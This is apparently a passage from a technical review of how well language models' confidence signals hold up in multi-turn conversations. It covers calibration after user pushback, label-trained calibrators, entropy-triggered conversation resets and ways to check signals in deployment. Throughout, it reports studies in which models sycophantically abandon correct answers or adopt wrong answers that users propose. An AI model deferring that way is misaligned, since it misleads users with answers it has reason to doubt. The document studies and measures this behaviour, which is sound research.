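ECE@T is the ordinary ECE computed only from the replies at turn T. Pooling all turns can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose every reply has a confidence of 0.7, but accuracy is 0.9 at turn 1 and 0.5 at turn 2. With the same number of replies at each turn, the pooled ECE is 0, while ECE@1 and ECE@2 are both 0.2.

The first two turns cover the same questions, so they are directly comparable. Later turns include only conversations in which the model had not yet changed its answer, so they cover a different, more stable set.

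For Llama 3.1 8B, with confidence measured by length-normalised likelihood, the error rose from turn 1 to turn 2 by 19.98 points on TriviaQA, 14.24 on SciQ and 10.30 on NQ (10.85 according to the paper's main table). The model had become overconfident. Of the conversations in which confidence increased, an average of 23.7% had moved from a right answer to a wrong one, so an operator watching for falling confidence would miss them.

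### How the signals compare

*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) had already examined whether users' suggestions distort uncertainty estimates as well as answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that suggestions can distort these estimates, by amounts that differ between signals. The table gives ECE, in percent, at turns 1 and 2. The first three columns of results are for Llama, and the last is the average over all nine combinations of model and question set.

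| Signal | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6.43 → 26.41 | 7.32 → 21.56 | 24.12 → 34.97 | 17.3 → 28.1 |
| Stated confidence | 21.96 → 41.72 | 15.12 → 32.09 | 41.67 → 51.12 | 29.5 → 40.3 |
| P(True) | 22.87 → 32.47 | 18.19 → 22.37 | 32.75 → 43.53 | 27.6 → 33.9 |
| Self-consistency | 19.77 → 28.10 | 32.98 → 30.10 | 20.94 → 21.79 | 25.6 → 29.3 |
| MTCal (trained on labels) | 5.04 → 2.31 | 5.39 → 6.39 | 5.18 → 6.07 | 5.8 → 4.5 |

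Self-consistency changed the least of the four signals that need no labels. For Llama, it barely changed on NQ and improved slightly on SciQ. But it was often worse than likelihood before the pushback, and afterward the two had almost the same average error.

The study does not report AUROC, so it does not show whether the signals can still rank right answers above wrong ones. Tran tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on 195 TriviaQA questions. Every second message disputed the answer and proposed a wrong one.

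| Signal | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.230 | 0.411 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.375 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| P(True) | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.852 | 0.862 |

Zhang, Li and colleagues used the same model and question collection as Tran. Both studies found that likelihood becomes less well calibrated, but Zhang, Li and colleagues also found larger calibration errors for P(True) (from 31.38 to 38.27) and stated confidence (from 43.58 to 58.23). The studies used different messages and perhaps different prompts to ask for confidence. In Tran's data, stated confidence stayed about 0.3 below accuracy at both turns, so its lower ECE is not a real improvement. P(True) is the best of the three measures for ranking disputed answers, but the evidence comes from one model and one kind of message.

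Asking a model for its confidence as a percentage can change how well it resists pushback. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), Qwen 2.5-7B's robustness to combined persuasion fell from 40.0% to 21.9% when it had to state its confidence, while Mistral 7B became more resistant. It is safer to ask for confidence in a copy of the conversation, as Feng and colleagues did with their medical cases.

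### Scoring the reply without the dispute

Zhang, Li and colleagues also computed the likelihood of the current reply given only the original question. They treat this as a baseline, but it also works as a remedy that needs no labels. The next table gives ECE at turn 2. The dataset appears to be TriviaQA, since nearly all the accompanying MTCal results match those for TriviaQA.

| Model | Likelihood with full history | Likelihood with question only |
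|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.41 | 8.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.38 | 24.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.46 | 10.28 |

A likely reason is that an answer adopted under pressure is often improbable given the question alone. The two methods should give identical results at turn 1 but differ by up to about one point, so differences that small mean little, but the improvement for Llama is far larger.

This method needs one extra pass through the model and no new text. It suits disputes that add no information, but in the city game it would discard every clue after the first message. A general system would therefore have to distinguish messages that add information from those that only object.

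### What correctness labels buy

MTCal is a small network that reads the language model's hidden states and outputs a confidence. Its training has three steps:

1. Collect conversations with pushback and mark every reply as right or wrong.
2. At each turn, sort the replies into bins by likelihood and compute the share of correct replies in each bin.
3. Average the last layer's hidden states over the input tokens, and train a two-layer network to predict that share. The language model itself does not change.

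With 800 training questions and 200 for validation, MTCal kept ECE below 10% at both turns in all nine combinations. A version trained on bins pooled over all turns did much worse. For Llama on TriviaQA, its ECE at turn 2 was 21.29%, compared with 2.31% for MTCal.

Much of the gain may therefore come from learning how accurate the model usually is at each turn. A lookup table could replace each likelihood with the share from step 2, using the same labels but no hidden states. The study does not include this control, so it is unclear how much the hidden states contribute.

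For Llama, MTCal's confidence is about right on average, but its Brier scores suggest that it separates right replies from wrong ones only modestly. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 or 0), given here as a percentage. MTCal scored 20.0 to 22.8, while a signal that always reports 0.5 would score 25.

Zhang, Li and colleagues trained MTCal on TriviaQA and tested it on SciQ and NQ to see whether the gain carries over to new questions. MTCal performed only slightly worse on these datasets. However, the test used the same eight pushback messages, so it doesn't show whether the gain carries over to other styles of pushback.

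The model's accuracy after pushback depends heavily on what the user says. In Tran's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered the same 200 questions and then received different second messages. Its accuracy afterwards was 0.30 if the user wrote only "I think that's wrong", 0.445 if the user also proposed a wrong answer, and 0.845 if the user proposed the right one. A network trained on hostile messages would be underconfident with a user who is usually right, unless it could distinguish the two kinds of user from the hidden states.

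Tran also trained a linear probe on first-turn hidden states and applied it unchanged after the pushback. On held-out questions, the probe's ECE rose from 0.118 to 0.260 and its AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.649. MTCal is trained on pushback and may degrade less, but some of its gain would probably disappear with messages unlike those in its training data.

Another risk is that such a network raises its confidence score just because the model repeats an answer. The score from Tran's probe rose when the user simply asked again and the answer stayed wrong. This held on unseen questions for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not for four other models. In an example published with MTCal, the model repeats a correct answer, "Henry IV", through two objections, and its confidence rises from 0.65 to 0.69 and then 0.75. The same increase would be harmful if the answer were wrong.

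### The ConfChat decoding rule

ConfChat uses MTCal's confidence while the model is writing. At each step, it takes the five most probable next tokens and gives each a score:

score = 0.4 × probability + 0.6 × MTCal confidence

In later turns, ConfChat also uses the candidate tokens and scores from the first turn. If a token is in both the first turn's list and the current turn's list, ConfChat adds its two scores. It then picks the token with the highest total.

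Suppose a model first names Canberra as the capital of Australia, with a probability of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8, for a score of 0.84. After the user objects, Canberra's probability drops to 0.25 and its score to 0.58. Sydney now has a probability of 0.7 but a confidence of only 0.3, for a score of 0.46. Ordinary decoding would choose Sydney, but ConfChat adds the scores from both turns and chooses Canberra, with a total of 1.42, provided Sydney was not in the first list.

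ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by 1.30% on average and kept accuracy fairly stable over later turns. But it makes the model more likely to keep its first answer even when that answer is wrong. A correct suggestion from the user that was not among the first five candidates can score at most 1, while a token in both lists can score up to 2. None of the eight test messages was designed to supply a correct answer, so the experiments do not measure this effect. ConfChat is also slow because it has to run the model on five candidates for every token it writes.

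### A changed answer as a warning sign

If a model drops its answer after a bare challenge, the answer may have had little support. A system could therefore challenge each answer on a copy of the conversation and treat a change as a sign of error, without any labels. This works only if wrong answers change more often than right ones. For a signal with only two values,

AUROC = (1 + P(change | wrong) − P(change | right)) / 2

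*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that "Are you sure?" made DeepSeek-V3 change 60.1% of its wrong answers and 27.0% of its right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.67 for detecting wrong answers. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also found that models give in to pushback more often when their original answer was wrong. However, many changes can still be false alarms, especially when errors are rare. At DeepSeek-V3's rates, if half of the first answers were wrong, 69% of the changed answers would have been wrong originally, but if a tenth were wrong, only 20% would have been.

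In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) challenged four models' answers to 200 reasoning and maths problems. They counted changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, but not from one wrong answer to another. Their counts therefore give only a range for the share of changes in which the original answer was wrong. The lower bound assumes that no wrong answer changed to another wrong one, and the upper bound assumes that every initially wrong answer changed.

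| Model | First answers wrong | Changes marking an error, "Are you sure?" | Changes marking an error, "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.5% | 78–94% | 44–69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.5% | 53–88% | 11–43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.5% | 8–48% | 27–69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 63.5% | 67–95% | 56–90% |

Random flags would mark errors at the rate in the second column. Asking "Are you sure?" clearly beats that rate for Gemini and Claude, but it may do worse than chance for GPT-5.2, because the model abandoned 72 of its 133 right answers. Claude abandoned only 9 of its 131 right answers after "Are you sure?" but 93 after "You are wrong!". A system would have to choose its challenge separately for each model, and choosing well requires labelled answers.

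The wording of the rest of the prompt also affects how often models abandon their answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) moved a formatting instruction from the challenge to the original question and reworded it slightly. This raised the rate of abandoned answers by 19.0 points for one model and lowered it by 7.8 points for another on the same questions.

The length of the reply also matters. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged models' answers to multiple-choice questions, let them write up to 96 or 1,024 tokens in reply, and then read off their final answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on general-knowledge questions.

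| Longest reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy | Lowest possible AUROC of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points | 0.52 |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points | 0.65 |

The values in the last column are minimums because they leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. When the model was allowed to reason, it corrected many more errors, so a changed answer became a more reliable sign that the first answer was wrong.

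Lee also derives the condition under which a challenge improves accuracy. If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy rises when a < c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the initial accuracy was 0.66, below the limit of 0.76.

Zhang, Li and colleagues limited replies to a short phrase at every turn, and Tran's main messages also asked for brief answers. Models in both studies therefore had little chance to correct themselves when the user pushed back. Calibration might suffer less with full replies, but neither study tested that.

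Tran found 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B repeated when asked again, and asking in a fresh chat corrected none of them. When the model could abstain, it did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly twice. Abstention therefore separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.66, so it provides some information about errors that repetition misses.

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, look at instability over a longer conversation. They extend it to 20 replies with follow-up prompts and compute an uncertainty signal S for each reply. Their SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in the sequence:

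SpikeScore = max |S(k+1) − 2S(k) + S(k−1)|

SpikeScore is 0 for a steady rise of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 for a jump and return of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2. For Llama 3.1 8B, SpikeScore computed from token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.643 for the same signal on the first answer alone. The best label-free version reached 0.760, and the main version, which uses a classifier trained on labelled answers, reached 0.786, so labels added little here. The method needs 19 extra replies for every answer it checks.

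### Separating doubt from deference

A model may change its answer because it had weak grounds for it (doubt) or because someone disagreed (deference). Only doubt indicates that the original answer was unreliable.

One way to separate them is to calculate how much a disagreement should matter. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told the model that another language model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other option. This adviser was fictitious. If the model's initial confidence is p and the adviser's accuracy is q, Bayes' rule gives the confidence that should remain:

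p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q)

If a model has confidence p = 0.8 in its first answer and the opposing advice is correct with probability q = 0.7, the model's confidence should fall to 0.63. An ideal reasoner switches answers only if p is below q. The table compares this ideal reasoner with Gemma 3 12B when the model could not see its first answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
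|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma's switching point is the initial confidence below which it changed its answer more than half the time. An adviser with 50% accuracy is guessing and should have no influence. On average, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but 1.10 times as far after agreeing advice. Doubt about its initial answer also contributed to its changes of answer, because the model switched less often when its initial confidence was high.

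When given opposing advice, Gemma changed 39.2% of its first answers if they were visible to it and 85.0% if they were hidden. The adviser was another model, not the user, so the experiment measures sensitivity to disagreement in general.

Experiments can also separate the user's objection from any answer the user proposes. Tran did this with Qwen2.5-7B, which had answered 119 of 200 questions correctly.

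| Second message | Right answers lost, of 119 | Wrong answers corrected, of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 5 | 0 |
| Objects, proposes nothing | 71 | 12 |
| Proposes a wrong answer, no objection | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and proposes a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| Objects and proposes the right answer | 15 | 65 |

The model adopted answers the user proposed even when the user did not object to the model's own answer. Gupta and colleagues found a similar effect in other models, where naming an answer raised the share of matching replies by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. A challenge meant to reveal a model's uncertainty should therefore not name an alternative answer.

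P(True) may help identify deference. When Qwen2.5-7B switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. The model wrote the user's answer but assigned it a low probability of being true. If P(True) drops sharply when an answer changes, a system could treat the change as deference and keep the original answer. Tran reports this pattern for only one model.

Models can also abandon correct answers when no user objects. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. When models received each other's arguments, which model was challenged explained 76.7% of the variation, and the source of the argument explained only 12.0%. A high rate of changed answers may thus reflect the model more than the question.

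Lee looked for doubt and deference in hidden states. Lee trained a classifier to distinguish wrong answers that the model kept from those it corrected, then tested it on right answers that the model kept or abandoned. With short replies, the classifier predicted which right answers the model would abandon with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.69. With full replies, it added no predictive power beyond the model's initial confidence. Correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones seem to share a cause when the model has to answer at once, but not when it can reason first.

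Initial confidence also only partly predicts whether a model will abandon a right answer. With full replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 0.9, compared with 13.6% of its right answers overall. Apologies are an even less reliable sign. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies by conceding to the user but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers, so a monitor should compare the model's answers before and after the user pushes back.

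A system could also challenge the model's answer and separately sample new answers to the original question. If the samples disagree with each other, a change after the challenge probably reflects uncertainty. If they all agree and the answer changes only after the challenge, the change is more likely to be deference to the user. None of these studies tested this combination, and it would wrongly favour the original answer whenever every sample repeats the same mistake.

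## Experiments that act on the signal

A system can use an uncertainty signal to decide when to step in. Researchers can then check whether conversations end better, in addition to comparing the signal with errors.

Suppose 40 of 100 conversations will fail if left alone. A repair, such as restarting from a clean summary, prevents half of these failures but causes a tenth of the other conversations to fail. The table gives the expected results of four ways of choosing which conversations to repair.

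| Conversations repaired | Failures rescued | Successes spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 chosen at random | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 40 flagged by a signal, 30 of them failing | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| All 100 | 20 | 6 | 14 |

Random repairs gain 5.6, so a signal can beat no repair without containing any information. The evidence that it does contain information is the difference between 14 and 5.6, because both rows involve 40 repairs. In this example, repairing everything works just as well, so the signal saves computing time but doesn't improve accuracy over repairing everything.

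Kamiński and colleagues tested their clarification gate against a random control, and the probe's timing was clearly better than random. ConfChat applies its confidence score to every token, so it has no timing to compare with a random control.

### A reset triggered by entropy

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, restart a conversation when the model's token entropy jumps. After each reply, the system works as follows:

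1. Software computes the mean token entropy of the reply.
2. It subtracts the mean token entropy of the previous reply. If the rise exceeds a threshold τ, a reset begins.
3. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single prompt, without its own earlier replies.
4. A fresh copy of the model, with no history, answers this prompt.
5. The conversation continues from the new prompt and answer.

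This example uses the snowball problem with invented entropies. By turn 3, the user has asked how long Jay needs and added that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. The four tokens of the turn 2 reply have entropies of 0.10, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.15, with a mean of 0.15. The four tokens of the turn 3 reply have entropies of 0.10, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, with a mean of 0.20. The rise of 0.05 exceeds the threshold of 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the model rewrites the messages, perhaps as "Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour. How long does he need to make 60?" The fresh copy answers three hours, which is still wrong because the user has not yet mentioned the melting, but the new history is short and clear when that detail arrives. The same rise would not trigger a reset for GPT-4o, whose threshold is 0.3.

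The rule triggers a reset only when entropy rises suddenly, so ten rises of 0.02 nats in a row would add 0.20 nats without a reset. A model that gradually settles on a wrong answer, like the one that chose Chiang Mai, would not trigger a reset either, because its entropy falls.

To choose τ, the researchers ran each model on about 80 turns of maths problems from outside the test set and recorded the changes in entropy. They then set τ at the percentile of those changes that matched the model's score on complete maths problems. GPT-4.1 scores about 90%, so its threshold is the 90th percentile, and only the largest tenth of the changes would exceed it. This step uses reference answers, but only to get one number per model. The reasoning is loose, because a percentage of problems solved is used as a percentile of turns. In a check with Llama, the chosen threshold of 0.03 did better than 0.05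 or 0.08. A threshold of 0 caused more resets and gave equal or smaller gains.

### How much performance improved

Khalid and colleagues tested five models on five of the six sharded tasks, leaving out document summaries. They ran each model three times on 100 questions per task, or 50 for table captions. The table shows the published results averaged over the five tasks.

| Model | Threshold τ | Shards per reset | Sharded, no resets | With resets | All shards in one message |
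|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 5 | 28.8 | 50.9 | 46.0 |
| Phi-4 | 0.1 | 7 | 36.4 | 59.2 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.2 | 29 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.2 | 38 | 56.2 | 77.0 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 51 | 51.4 | 74.1 | 79.2 |

The paper's main result is an average gain of 56.6%, the mean of the five models' relative improvements. The average score rose 23 points, from 43.4 to 66.6.

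Every model gains between 21 and 28 points, although Llama resets ten times as often as GPT-4o. A question has about six shards, so GPT-4o resets about once every eight or nine questions. GPT-4o's average rose by 23 points, but resets could account for only about 12 of them, even if every reset turned a complete failure into a complete success.

This calculation assumes that the figure of 51 shards per reset pools all the tasks. It might instead be the average of five separate ratios, one per task. In that case, with six shards per question in each task, the average would have to be no more than about 41 for resets alone to explain GPT-4o's gains. Under either reading, something other than the resets must have contributed.

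The baseline is one likely source. Khalid and colleagues took the scores without resets from Laban and colleagues instead of running their own system with the resets switched off. Such scores vary between laboratories. For GPT-4o-mini on database queries, Laban and colleagues report 40.2, while Liu and colleagues, who put the shards in a logical order, measured 52.5. On tool calls, Laban and colleagues report the higher score, 52.4 compared with 45.5.

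The copied baseline also distorts the reported 35.3% fall in unreliability. Unreliability is the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of a model's scores on one instruction, which Laban and colleagues computed from ten runs and Khalid and colleagues from three. With the usual interpolation between scores, a model that solves a task half the time has an expected unreliability of about 98 with ten runs and 60 with three, a 39% fall with no change in its behaviour. The effect is smaller for tasks that a model nearly always solves, but the published fall is not good evidence that resets make models more dependable.

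### Random and fixed resets

Khalid and colleagues also compared entropy with two other triggers, using Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions per task. One fired at random, with no limit on how often. The other fired after every five shards, which matches Llama's average rate of resets over all tasks.

| Task | Trigger | Gain over sharded baseline | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | entropy | 0.400 | 96 |
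| Database queries | every five shards | 0.261 | 44 |
| Tool calls | entropy | 0.125 | 41 |
| Tool calls | every five shards | 0.085 | more than 41 |
| Tool calls | random | 0.045 | more than 41 |

On database queries, triggering resets by entropy raised the score more than the fixed schedule did, but it used over twice as many resets. The fixed schedule gained more per reset, at 0.59 points compared with 0.42. This does not prove that its timing was better, because later resets may have fewer failures left to fix. But the comparison cannot show whether the larger total gain with entropy came from better timing or from more frequent resets.

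The tool-call result is better evidence because entropy produced the largest gain with the fewest resets. But the differences are small. Adding the three gains to the copied baseline of 45.5% gives accuracies of 58%, 54% and 50%. With 50 questions and three runs each, the standard error of a difference is roughly 6 to 10 points, so gaps of 4 and 8 points could be due to chance. Having fewer resets may also be an advantage in itself, since each rewrite can lose details.

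Khalid and colleagues argue that the number of resets adapts to how confused the model is. Entropy may well identify harder tasks, but a useful trigger must also fire at the right turn within a task. Testing whether entropy does this would require comparing the entropy-triggered resets with random resets made at the same rate in each task.

The paper does not measure how often entropy spikes coincide with errors. It could have compared the number of right and wrong answers at turns with and without a spike, since the experiment already marked the answers. The closest check it reports is on reply length. For Phi-4, changes in entropy were almost uncorrelated with changes in reply length (rank correlation −0.01), so longer replies do not explain the resets.

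### Extra attempts and the rewrite itself

A correct answer at any turn counts as a success, as in the original sharded experiment. This rule does not in itself favour resets over ordinary sharded conversations, but it gives both an advantage over a single message, where the model gets only one attempt. Llama scored 52.0 on Python functions with resets, 21.2 when it received all the shards at once, and 27.4 with the original instruction. If each attempt had a 27.4% chance of success, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 47% of the time. Khalid and colleagues attribute such results to step-by-step reasoning combined with timely resets, but repeated attempts are a simpler explanation.

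A reset may also give the model an extra attempt, if both the reply that triggered it and the fresh reply count. Li and colleagues tested whether a second attempt explains the benefit of removing a model's earlier replies, in the study that replaced those replies with "Acknowledged". They took 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done worse than with a single message, and regenerated the last reply with and without the replacement. Scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.36 higher with the replacement. Both versions were second attempts, so the extra attempt does not explain the difference.

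The gain in these 40 conversations, which had already gone wrong, was far larger than the small average gain over all conversations and models. This suggests that a good trigger could be useful, but Li and colleagues found the 40 conversations by grading the answers, so the experiment does not show that entropy could find them.

Rewriting also helps without any trigger. Liu and colleagues' rewritten transcripts raised GPT-4o-mini's average score on four tasks from 53.6 to 73.9. The quality of the rewrite matters, because an ordinary summary raised the average to only 54.7 and a memory system that stores facts about the user raised it to 56.5.

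Repeating the user's information is less effective if the model's old replies stay in the history. Laban and colleagues repeated all earlier shards at every turn, which raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 65.3. Repeating them only once, at the end, raised it to 76.6, but a real system doesn't know which message will be the last. ERGO consolidates the user's messages and removes the model's replies, but its experiments don't separate the two effects.

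These results are good evidence that starting over helps when a model has gone wrong, but there is weak evidence that a rise in entropy indicates the right time to start over.

### Dropping doubtful answers from the history

A system can also continue the conversation and remove only the replies it doubts, but it must choose them carefully because some earlier replies are useful. Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had produced worse results than their single-message versions. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation improved the result, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% made it worse. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted the effect of replacing it, and none of the internal measurements they tried on Qwen3-14B predicted that effect consistently across tasks.

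*Realistic Conversational Question Answering with Answer Selection based on Calibrated Confidence* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used a model's own confidence to make this choice. The models it tested, BERT and RoBERTa, answer a series of questions by selecting text from a given passage. Researchers had often tested such models with the correct earlier answers in the conversation history, which a deployed system does not have. Jeong and colleagues instead used the model's own answers and dropped those with low confidence or high entropy. To calculate the entropy, they ran the model several times with different parts of the network switched off and averaged the probabilities.

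The table gives F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the reference answer, on two sets of conversational questions.

| Earlier answers in the history | QuAC, BERT | QuAC, RoBERTa | CoQA, BERT | CoQA, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.44 | 61.24 | 70.83 | 75.56 |
| All of the model's answers | 55.76 | 61.53 | 71.28 | 75.42 |
| Only confident answers | 57.03 | 62.47 | 72.00 | 76.52 |
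| Only low-entropy answers | 57.35 | 62.33 | 72.08 | 76.33 |
| Correct answers | 59.86 | 65.08 | 72.79 | 77.62 |

Filtering gained 0.7 to 1.6 points over keeping every answer. Unlike Khalid and colleagues, they also checked the signal directly and found that answers with low confidence or high entropy had much lower F1 scores than the rest. They did not compare the filter with dropping the same number of answers at random. They also trained the filtered models on histories with some answers missing, so part of the gain may come from that training.

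The filter can remove a correct answer that the model needs later. In one conversation about the pop group Girls Aloud, the user asks twice what else the group did. The model correctly names an autobiography the first time, but the filter drops this answer as too uncertain. The second time, the model names the autobiography again because it no longer has a record of its first answer.

### Later methods for repairing the history

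*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler rules for shortening the history on real conversations, which the ERGO experiments did not include. Four models, including GPT-5.2, replied using shortened histories, and GPT-5 compared these replies with ones based on the full history. Replacing each earlier model reply with a one-sentence summary often matched or beat keeping the full history. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and deleting everything before the current message lowered it substantially.

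One reason is that 36.4% of follow-up messages made sense on their own. Old replies can also introduce errors. In one conversation, a user received code for one method of plotting data, then asked for another, t-SNE. The model still had the old code in its history and copied over a setting that did not belong in the new code.

Other messages depend on an earlier reply. After asking for references, one user wrote "The second one is not working." If a reset kept only the user's messages, the context would no longer contain the reference the user meant. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict when a model's earlier replies should be included. The classifier uses the prompt and the history, but not the model's uncertainty about its answer.

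Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, use uncertainty to find the specific misunderstanding that caused a failure. Their method, LOCI, starts when the user rejects a proposal. It treats each earlier interpretation of the user's wishes as a filter on a list of candidates, and estimates the probability that the filter wrongly removed what the user wants:

probability that interpretation i is wrong = Σ b(x) × [1 if interpretation i excludes x, otherwise 0]

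Here b(x) is the estimated probability that candidate x is the user's target. It is lower for candidates that could be right only if several interpretations were wrong.

For example, an assistant searches for a direct flight before 6 p.m., but the user asked for one after 6 p.m. and rejects its proposal. Suppose only three other flights remain plausible and are equally likely. The time limit alone excludes two of them, and the ban on stops alone excludes the third. The time limit is then wrong with probability 2/3, and the ban on stops with probability 1/3.

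LOCI removes an interpretation if this probability is very high, asks the user to confirm it if the probability is intermediate, and otherwise keeps it. In free-form conversations in four domains, LOCI needed 46 to 79% fewer additional turns than the strongest alternative to reach the right answer after a failure. In a controlled test with the highest rate of inserted errors, it ranked a wrong interpretation first in 74.4% of failed conversations, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative.

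LOCI needs no reference answers, but the user must notice the failure and say so. It also needs a finite list of candidates that includes the target, and the experiments assume that users answer confirmation questions correctly.

### Showing confidence to users

A system can display its confidence and leave the decision to the user. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested such displays in an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot's correct or incorrect answer about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug.

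Some participants saw no indicator. Others saw a high or low confidence label, the same information in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or sources together with cautious or confident wording. They rated the answer and the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether the answer was correct, and then rated the chatbot again.

High confidence raised perceived accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77. Before participants learned whether the answer was correct, trust was highest with the simple labels and lowest with the percentages, but this difference was also small. Once they knew, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected trust, while the correctness of the answer had a very large effect.

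People who know an answer is wrong have little use for an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, so it is unsurprising that the effect disappeared. The small effect before they knew matters more for chatbot design, because that is when users need the indicator. But participants did not have to act on the answer, so they had little reason to study the display closely.

The researchers assigned the confidence levels themselves and showed high confidence with wrong answers as well as right ones. The experiment can therefore show how people react to displayed confidence, but not whether an accurate signal would improve their decisions. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

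They also suggest that chatbots should show low confidence when in doubt, because trust fell more after a confident error than after a correct answer labelled low-confidence. That comparison mixes the effect of the label with the effect of the answer being wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence display and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Part of this difference may arise because high confidence had raised the first rating.

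Users may also misread a well-calibrated number. In interviews with eight people, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so checking it again was unnecessary. In a survey of 1,000 users, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer.

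## Checking a signal when a deployed system supplies no answers

A signal that worked on trivia or simulated customers may fail with a chatbot's real users. To check it without reference answers, the operator needs another way to identify wrong replies. Four substitutes are available, but none measures correctness exactly.

| Substitute | What it measures | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| User's next message | whether the user is dissatisfied and says so | the user believes a false answer |
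| Task outcome | whether the conversation achieved its goal | every statement is true, but the task fails |
| Another model's verdict | whether the reply looks right to that model | both models believe the same falsehood |
| Marks by people | whether the reply is right, as far as people can establish | too few marks to compare signals |

### The user's next message

In *What is wrong with you?*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022) trained a model to score a voice assistant's replies without human ratings. The training target was the sentiment of the user's next utterance, on a scale from −3 to 3, plus one point if the user kept talking. In conversations with real users, the model's scores correlated at only 0.22 with annotators' judgements of whether each reply was appropriate, compared with 0.29 for a model trained on such judgements. The sentiment scores relied partly on tone of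 voice. With text alone, a plain "no" in answer to a question counted as negative, even if the question was fine.

Later studies look for specific user reactions. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user messages in 109 conversations from two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They distinguished four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying that the reply is wrong, explaining how to correct it, and asking for something it left out. At later turns, more than half of user messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. But a request to label a plot's axis counts as negative feedback, even though the plot may be correct. Praise can mislead too, because some users praised models for complying with harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini also detected feedback poorly. It found only 36% of all feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged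 were feedback.

In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used labels from users who had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such a reply. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is also 17.8% for random guessing. The best model that read only the user's message reached 33.1%. The same model reached 32.0% when it read only the chatbot's reply, so for this model the user's reaction was hardly more informative than the reply. One dissatisfied user, who had asked for an Instagram profile text, responded "SHORTER", which expresses a preference rather than pointing to an error.

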